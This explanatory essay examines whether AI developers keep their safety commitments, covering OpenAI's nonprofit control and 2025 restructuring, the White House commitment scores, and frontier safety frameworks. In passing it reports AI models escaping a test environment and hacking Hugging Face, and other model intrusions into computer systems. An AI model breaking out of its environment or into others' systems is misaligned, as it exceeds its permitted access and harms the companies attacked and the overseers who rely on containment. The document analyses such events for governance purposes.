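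The nonprofit owned the entity that managed the company, so the nonprofit's board could run the business rather than just vote as a shareholder. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign led by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, quotes the company's operating agreement, under which the company's duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". If the directors neglected the mission, an attorney general could take them to court. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

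However, humanity did not choose the directors, and OpenAI had left itself some room to change the structure. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI described the company as "legally and personally" committed to its mission but added that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They needed nobody's permission, and no court overturned their decision. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to resign, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

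During the crisis, OpenAI's chief strategy officer reportedly told Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal, that her vote had violated her duties. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* points out that Toner's duty was to humanity, not shareholders. In an ordinary company, a director who put so much of the shareholders' money at risk would have had more to explain. Some investors considered suing the board, but they had signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their returns.

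The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not make anyone keep working for the company without him. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same research outside the board's control, and the board would have been left with a nearly empty company. Even a director who cared only about the mission had good reason to give way. In practice, the board could overrule management only as far as the employees and Microsoft would tolerate.

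The directors did not say that they had dismissed Altman because of a dangerous model, so the episode is an imperfect test of what would happen if directors blocked one. Employees might have accepted a delay more readily than the loss of their chief executive, though they would have had money at stake in either case.

### The plan to end nonprofit control, and its reversal

Thirteen months later, OpenAI announced plans to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI explained that it again needed more money than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. It also complained that the existing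 structure kept the board from directly considering investors' interests, a restriction investors had accepted in 2019 when they signed the papers with the purple box.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, warned of "red flags" and feared that a rich nonprofit would be an excuse to let the corporation become a normal company. In April 2025, former employees and other critics asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, rather than to build it, and that giving up control over how AGI is built would threaten that purpose.

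Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing the restructuring since October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was conducting his own investigation. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to "hearing from civic leaders" and to discussions with the offices of both attorneys general. Jennings's office described the same events as "engagement and prompting".

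The campaigners were only partly reassured because OpenAI had not explained what "control" would mean. A controlling shareholder can normally elect directors but cannot give them orders. Not For Private Gain's letter of May 2025 explained why the power to elect directors might not be enough. The new corporation's directors might decide that their duty to balance profit and mission required them to release a profitable but risky model. The nonprofit could fire them, but their replacements would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. The power to replace directors would not guarantee that the mission came first unless their duties changed too.

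In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the attorneys general wrote to the board that safety was part of OpenAI's charitable mission and that they would enforce that mission. They approved the restructuring on October 28, subject to conditions.

### What the California memorandum requires

In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments from the nonprofit. Jennings set similar conditions in a separate statement.

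On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This partly answers the campaigners' objection, since replacement directors would no longer have to weigh profit against safety. The nonprofit also keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the corporation must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's safety-related actions. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the corporation but may attend all its board meetings.

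The committee's powers are not entirely clear. The memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published, and it does not define a safety or security issue. The only drastic measure it names is halting a release. It does not mention stopping a model's training, which Anthropic once promised to do, though the committee might claim that power because it oversees safety practices during development.

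The nonprofit holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors and a right to remove them. While it holds these shares, the corporation needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business, create new shares that can vote on directors, or weaken the Class N rights. These powers do not depend on how much of the company the nonprofit owns. However, the nonprofit's board can give up the Class N shares, and the memorandum does not specify on what grounds.

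**Notice of changes.** The nonprofit must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice is valid only if it includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine the proposal. The nonprofit must also give him advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority, but with no set notice period. He cannot veto any of these changes, so if he objected to one and the nonprofit persisted, he would have to persuade a court to stop it.

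The memorandum lasts until both parties agree in writing to end it. A court in San Francisco settles disputes. The memorandum specifies no fines, and only Bonta's office and the nonprofit are parties to it, so a member of the public who thought OpenAI had broken its terms would have to persuade the attorney general to act. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that what OpenAI had told him was accurate, and he reserved all his rights.

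Unlike Anthropic, which could withdraw its promise to pause on its own, OpenAI therefore cannot cancel this commitment alone. It can still change much of the structure in the memorandum if the nonprofit consents and gives notice where required. The notice period gives an official three weeks to prepare a challenge, whereas Anthropic's policy can change the day the company publishes a new version.

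### What the nonprofit kept and what it lost

The table below draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares the outcome with the old structure and the first plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full power to manage it | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and can block unsafe releases |
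| Attorneys general's oversight | Everything the nonprofit managed | Almost none of the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
| AGI, once developed | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of shares, and all profit above the caps | Reportedly worth $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26% of shares, worth $130 billion, and a right to more |
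| Promise to help a safer rival that is close to AGI | In OpenAI's charter | Not mentioned | Charter kept, but this promise is not legally binding on the corporation |

When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the corporation. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

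The nonprofit's largest financial loss was its right to profits above the caps. The value of that right depends on how successful OpenAI becomes, as a simplified example shows.

*Example – A cap or a quarter of the shares*

Suppose investors put $10 billion into a company and may earn up to 100 times that amount, or $1 trillion, with a nonprofit receiving everything above the cap. If the company pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets nothing, whereas a 26% stake without a cap would have given it $260 billion. If the company pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $4 trillion under the cap but would get only $1.3 trillion from the stake. It would receive the same amount under either arrangement at a payout of about $1.35 trillion ($1 trillion ÷ 0.74).

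OpenAI's real caps varied between investors and it has not published them all, so outsiders can't calculate this accurately. The example still shows why both sides could claim to be right about the money. The foundation is much richer than it would have been if OpenAI had achieved only moderate success under the old rules, but it has given up most of the gains from the extraordinary success that the caps were designed for. Altman wrote in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer made sense with many competitors. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* replies that investors would hardly have fought to remove the caps unless they thought OpenAI might reach them.

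### Is the remaining control real?

Critics who regard the nonprofit's control as illusory mostly point to the overlap between the two boards. In October 2025, the foundation had nine directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. When the foundation's board decides whether to remove the corporation's directors, most of its members are therefore judging themselves. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain, thinks this seriously weakens the foundation's power to appoint and remove directors.

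The memorandum requires a majority of the corporation's directors to be independent, but the attorneys general left the corporation's own board to decide who qualifies and whether a director's business connections matter. Obsolete notes that three directors whom OpenAI considers independent ran businesses that were its customers or could profit from its work, though this does not show that any of them made a bad decision.

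Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the threshold is two-thirds of all votes, these shareholders, who hold 74% of the shares, would need about nine in ten of their own votes to remove a director. If new share sales reduced the foundation's stake to 20%, the other shareholders would need about five in six. The foundation could appoint replacements, but directors might still hesitate to annoy the investors who could remove them.

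Some critics also think the nonprofit received too little. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that it should have received more than half the shares. He has called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. This complaint is separate from the one about safety, since a nonprofit with more money would not necessarily have more power to stop a release.

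Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring, judged the outcome more favourably. It still considered it "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", but found it "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, mainly because of the rules on safety decisions. Under that plan, nobody outside the corporation would have had the power to stop an unsafe model on the nonprofit's behalf. The campaigners also thought the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more actively than before, because the attorneys general now had specific terms to enforce and regular meetings with its leaders.

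The critics' strongest point, the overlap between the boards, has less force on safety than on other matters. On safety, directors should consider only the mission, whichever board they are acting on, so those who serve on both have no conflicting legal duties. But they may not see a commercial decision as a safety decision. The campaigners regretted, for example, that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying. They also doubted that a few part-time directors could oversee a company of thousands without full-time staff of their own. The committee has real legal power, but can do little with it if it doesn't learn about a danger in time.

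### From the settlement to December 2026

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, had been suing it since 2024. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. His lawsuit could have undone the restructuring. Ruwitch (2026) reports that he wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit company, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and make OpenAI and Microsoft hand up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

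On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury took two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk announced an appeal the next day. The jury never considered whether OpenAI had wronged the charity, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) explains.

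In June, OpenAI took the first formal step towards selling shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warned investors of a financial risk: the foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the corporation through its Class N shares. For someone worried about safety, this is a strength, because the foundation can't lose control merely by selling shares or by owning a shrinking fraction of a growing company. It would be a weakness if the directors became careless, since a foundation that had sold its stake would lose no money of its own.

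Since the settlement, the main structural change has been to the foundation's board. In July 2026, two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. In September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second director to serve only on the foundation's board, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for appointing one. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) calls his appointment "the bare minimum" because nine of the foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. It also cites evidence from Musk's trial that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. However, Christiano's background is in the subject the foundation has to oversee. OpenAI met this term of the memorandum, but the critics object that the term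 was too easy to meet.

The more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued. He blames the hack on a lack of safeguards, CalMatters reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). He also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

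The lawsuit shows that an official who approved OpenAI's structure is still willing to sue the company, but it is weaker evidence that the structure works. The safety committee existed throughout and did not prevent the hack, which happened during testing rather than after a release. States can also sue companies for deception or public nuisance without having signed an agreement with them, so Bonta might have brought much the same case against a developer that had never been a charity.

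The foundation valued its shares and share rights in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The grants came to roughly 0.025% of its holdings, though this comparison is a little unfair because the foundation had received its new stake only two months before the year ended and could not easily sell it.

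### Goodwill or legal power?

The nonprofit's control of OpenAI was better protected than Anthropic's scaling policy, judged by the four questions of who can change a commitment, on what grounds, who can contest the change and what the developer loses by making it. To remove that control, OpenAI's directors had to be able to argue that the change served a charitable purpose, rather than merely publish a new document. If they could not, two officials could ask a court to stop them. OpenAI also spent most of a year negotiating over its first plan and accepted limits on its directors that it had not offered at the start.

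In May 2025, OpenAI reversed its plan to end the nonprofit's control. This is the closest case so far to an outsider with legal power stopping a developer from weakening a commitment. OpenAI had publicly explained why it wanted the change, but it dropped the plan within five months, while two attorneys general were deciding whether to object. OpenAI gave them much of the credit for the reversal. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, also wrote that the company "made several changes as a result of those discussions" with the attorneys general before the final settlement (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*).

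The officials' legal power is a more likely explanation for the reversal than the directors' goodwill. If goodwill had been enough, OpenAI would presumably not have proposed to end the nonprofit's control in the first place. The officials' power would have existed even if the directors had been less willing to listen. Goodwill may still have played a part, since the talks were private and no court ever ordered OpenAI to do anything. The directors may have found the campaigners' arguments convincing, or worried about their reputations or about Musk's lawsuit, which was already under way.

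An attorney general with the legal power to check a company may not use all of it, and may accept terms that many of the people he represents would reject. Obsolete's legal sources believed that OpenAI should have had to prove that the restructuring would advance its mission, and the article concludes that the attorneys general could have blocked the deal but "chose not to". The terms they accepted included the loss of the profit caps. They also had other interests to consider. OpenAI executives had reportedly suggested that the company might leave California if it did not get its way, and the first undertaking in Bonta's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there.

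The check also existed only because OpenAI's founders chose to set up a charity in 2015. California and Delaware could supervise the company through the nonprofit, but they have no such authority over a developer that began as a business. Even at OpenAI, their authority has shrunk along with the nonprofit's, since they can no longer intervene on behalf of the mission in ordinary commercial decisions.

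A republican would ask whether the people at risk control the officials. Voters in California and Delaware can remove an attorney general who protects them badly, which gives them some control over what OpenAI may do to them. But the charity's beneficiaries live all over the world, and someone in Lagos who thinks the settlement is too weak has no vote in either state and no right under the memorandum to take OpenAI to court.

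## Have developers kept their other safety commitments?

Anthropic's scaling policy and OpenAI's nonprofit control are well known partly because the companies changed them. They may not be typical, since developers have made many other commitments that attracted less attention. The first comprehensive attempt to check a set of commitments covered the ones that companies made to the White House in 2023.

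### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and developing watermarks for AI-generated images. The three-page text did not specify how much a company had to do to keep each one, and nobody was assigned to monitor compliance.

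*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turns the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the original text. The four researchers searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question where they found enough evidence of compliance. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. "Protecting children", for example, could mean preventing a model from producing abuse images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot.

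The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), although it had signed only five months before the search ended. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

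| Commitment | Average score | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that made neither could still get full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
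| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Testing by people who try to make models misbehave | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk listed |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
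| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because the study gives Palantir no points for security in one place and full marks in another. Security is the weakest area with either figure.

### What the scores leave out

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, but the company may have kept it without publishing any evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they did. A company with an excellent programme for catching disloyal employees might sensibly keep the details secret, and would then score the same as a company with no programme.

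The scoring was also generous in some respects, because the researchers gave companies credit for helpful steps even if other things they did undermined those steps. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

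The scores also don't show what difference the promises made. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but probably would have done so anyway to sell them. The researchers suggest that future signatories publish a report on what they did for each commitment, partly so that the public can tell whether they changed their behaviour.

A company's silence comes closest to proving a breach when the company had promised to report publicly. Eleven of the sixteen companies got no point for reporting safety evaluations, which they had promised to include in their public reports. But the July 2023 version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that released no such model could argue that it owed no report.

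### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI also set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to dedicate to this work, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". That amount was fixed, so the promise would become easier to keep as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and its total later reached 1,000, the promised 20 units would be only 2% of the total.

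The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, saying it would integrate the work into its other research. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for compute and had never provided the promised amount.

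If those accounts are accurate, OpenAI was well behind on its promise when it closed the team. It is harder to say that OpenAI broke the promise, because it had not published the total from which to calculate the 20% or said how much the researchers would receive each year. The four years also do not end until July 2027, so in principle OpenAI could still give the rest to other alignment researchers.

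### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The second version, published in April 2025, added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

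OpenAI set four conditions for using the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to respond to changes elsewhere in the industry. Anthropic gave a similar reason ten months later, when it withdrew its promise to pause.

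This revision loosened the policy and gave OpenAI discretion to adjust its requirements later without revising the policy again. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is valuable because it rules out secret ones. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the last one would be easy to meet if the rival were careless. If the rival had no safeguards, almost any safeguard would be more protective.

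The clause does not show that OpenAI has lowered a safeguard. In July 2025, three months after adding it, the company applied its precautions for high biological risk to ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI said it had chosen to be cautious, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

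Google published a set of AI principles in June 2018 after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. The principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. In its new principles, it promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a post explaining the new approach. They argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together.

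Google did not breach the pledge by removing it, and the 2018 text had warned that the list might evolve. But the revision made it harder for outsiders to show that Google was acting against its principles. Anyone who learned that Google was building a weapon could have pointed to the old text as proof. Now Google could reply that its oversight was appropriate, and the critic would have to argue about what "appropriate" means.

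On the same day, Google published a second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which gave more specific recommendations for protecting powerful models from theft. Google was weakening some commitments while strengthening others, so a reader who saw only one of the two announcements could have wrongly concluded that it was becoming less careful, or more careful, overall.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

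Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

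Part of this promise was easy to check because it had a deadline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies in its 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories. The six signatories that METR did not list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

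**Google** published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, well before the deadline, but was later criticised over transparency. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model, and published its first safety report on the model several weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them. The commitments require transparency but set no deadline for reporting on a new model, so Google can defend itself on their wording. It is harder to defend releasing the model before the report, since a model can cause harm whether or not its developer calls it experimental.

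Google tightened its framework the following month. The third version added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and expanded its coverage of models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down.

**Meta** kept its commitment on time by publishing its framework on February 3, 2025, a week before the Paris summit. In the framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" risk level and not to release one at the "high" level until it had reduced the risk. The promise was less demanding than it might appear, because a model would reach the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta described. Read literally, a dangerous model could fall outside that level if a competitor's model offered the same help.

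**xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, published only a draft framework, on the first day of the Paris summit. The draft applied to models that the company was not yet developing. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months but missed that deadline in May. It released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July, before publishing the finished framework on August 20.

Whether the draft satisfied the Seoul commitment is debatable, but xAI clearly broke its own promise to revise it within three months. It did eventually publish the framework, but it had released its most powerful model in the meantime, when a finished framework would have been most useful.

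### Why well-known cases can mislead

Most of these cases are familiar because a company weakened a commitment or someone accused it of breaking one. Journalists have much more reason to report that Google has dropped a pledge on weapons than that a developer has run the same tests as last year.

*Example – A year of news stories*

Suppose developers have 100 commitments in force. In one year, they loosen 10, tighten 10 and leave 80 unchanged. Reporters write one story each about eight of the loosened commitments, two of the tightened ones and two of the unchanged ones. Eight of the 12 stories, or 67%, are about loosened commitments, although developers loosened only 10% of their commitments.

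The evidence is also biased in the companies' favour, because developers announce their improvements and have little reason to publicise their failures. The public learned about the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power only because people who knew about it talked. Other breaches may have remained secret, so it would be a mistake simply to discount the bad news.

A fair count would start with a fixed list of commitments and follow each one, whatever happened to it. Most existing projects don't quite do this. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* compares its own approach with other projects, including the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers each year on 100 indicators of openness. The yearly scores can show developers becoming more or less open, but they measure what developers disclose, not whether developers have kept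 or changed their promises. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, comes closer with Watchtower, a log of edits to the companies' safety policies.

Even a complete log would be difficult to turn into a score. The earlier table groups the changes to Anthropic's scaling policy into six that made it stricter, six that made it looser and one that was neutral. A simple count would give the removal of the promise to pause, one of the six looser changes, the same weight as any other change. Someone has to judge how much each change matters, and people who disagree about that will draw different conclusions from the same log.

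### The White House accord of 2026

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later White House statements). All except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, are not among the six.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the accord's four layers of control should work. First, a company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities and makes sure that they don't break into computer systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.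 The provision on break-ins followed recent intrusions by developers' models, including four by Anthropic's.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the companies agreed on five dates with the administration's AI task force, which Stan lists:

| Deadline | What each company undertook to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
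| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These undertakings are more precise than most of the 2023 commitments. It should be easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it has "empowered" a safety team. But a company could meet every deadline and still have poor safeguards, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and the standards due in January are the companies' own internal standards. The last undertaking is weaker still. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" the committee meet by January 31, so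 a company that tried and failed could say it had complied.

Withdrawing would not itself break the law, because the accord is voluntary and, as Mascellino notes, creates no new regulatory requirements, but it would carry political risk. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that the task force has told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord also states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, and a prominent withdrawal might persuade Congress or the president to do so.

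It is hard to know how seriously companies should take this. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that companies were already "accepting responsibility". Amodei called it only "a start". According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to consider how the government should handle AI. Its members should know which companies have met the deadlines before they finish in mid-February. For now, the pressure on a company to stay in the accord depends largely on what the administration wants, and the administration could lose interest or change its mind.

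### Sorting the cases

The table separates what developers did to the text of a commitment from whether they complied with it. Some companies appear more than once because they treated some commitments differently from others.

| Outcome | Cases | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Google and Meta published safety frameworks before the Paris summit | Strong for publication, weaker for whether the frameworks reduce risk |
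| Tightened | Google added new risks to its framework in September 2025 | Strong for the text |
| Loosened by revision | Google dropped its weapons and surveillance pledge; OpenAI added its clause about rivals; Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause | Strong, because both the old and new texts are public |
| Breached | xAI missed its own deadline for a revised framework | Strong, though xAI published it three months late |
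| Possibly breached | OpenAI's computing pledge; Google's delayed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | The first relies on accounts from people close to the team, and Google disputes the second |
| Lapsed | No clear case; the 2023 White House commitments survived the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI | They would lapse once regulations covered the same issues, which is open to argument |
| Not yet due | The dated undertakings under the 2026 accord | The first deadline is December 31, 2026 |

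Based on the study of the White House commitments, there was public evidence of compliance for 53% of promises, or about 256 of the 480 combinations. The other 47% includes promises that companies may have kept in private, so it is not a breach rate. METR's list suggests that ten of the original sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments, or 63%, had published a framework, but this figure does not measure whether they followed it. The individual cases were not a random sample, so they do not support a percentage.

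The cases in this table show that developers sometimes weaken important commitments without breaking them. Clear cases of loosening by revision outnumber clear breaches by three to one, but that ratio may reflect what outsiders can see more than how developers behave. Outsiders can usually compare the public texts from before and after a revision, but they may not learn of a breach unless the commitment had a deadline, as xAI's did, or someone inside the company speaks up.

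## Can a developer bind itself?

In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that a sovereign is not subject to the laws he makes. Because the sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, Hobbes considers him free of it even before he repeals it: "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". A developer whose own board can replace its safety policy is in much the same position.

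In practice, being bound comes in degrees, though Hobbes treats it as all or nothing. Repealing a rule can take time, attract attention or cost money, and this may deter someone who would have broken a private resolution. It therefore helps to ask who can undo a commitment, what might deter them from undoing it, and who is entitled to complain.

### Ulysses and his crew

The philosopher Jon Elster based his account of self-binding on Homer's Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast, told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release, and blocked their ears with wax. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster says that people bind themselves when they make a decision now that sets up some process in the outside world, in order to make a later decision more likely, so a resolution that exists only in someone's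 head does not count.

Ulysses stayed bound because his crew followed his earlier order instead of his later one and could not hear the Sirens. A developer's employees are less dependable, since many own shares and would profit from the model release they might need to prevent.

Economists who write about credible commitment study how someone such as a borrower can convince other people to trust a promise, whereas Ulysses distrusted himself. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the "right" to be sued allows companies to make promises that other people will believe. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made a similar argument about the English crown in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). Lenders were wary of kings who could refuse to repay them. After the revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament's control over public money, the government's debt rose from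 about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. War gave the government a reason to borrow, but North and Weingast argue that lenders would not have lent so much if the king had kept the power to default.

On both accounts, the person making the commitment needs someone else to enforce it. Occasionally a physical act is enough. A general who burns the bridge behind his army prevents a retreat without anyone's help, and a developer that deletes a dangerous model cannot release it later, although it can train another. But most safety commitments concern decisions that a company will face repeatedly, so they need someone who can stop the company from breaking them each time.

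### Publication, staff reports and public benefit status

Publishing a commitment is the easiest way for a developer to involve outsiders. Anyone can complain if the company changes the text, but nobody can make it restore the old version, so the only penalty for a change is whatever damage it does to the company's reputation.

Employees see much that the public cannot, so a channel for reporting violations makes it harder for a company to break its rules in secret. But the company usually runs the channel and decides who acts on the reports. It may also influence whether staff can speak to anyone else. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI released former employees from the promise about a week later.

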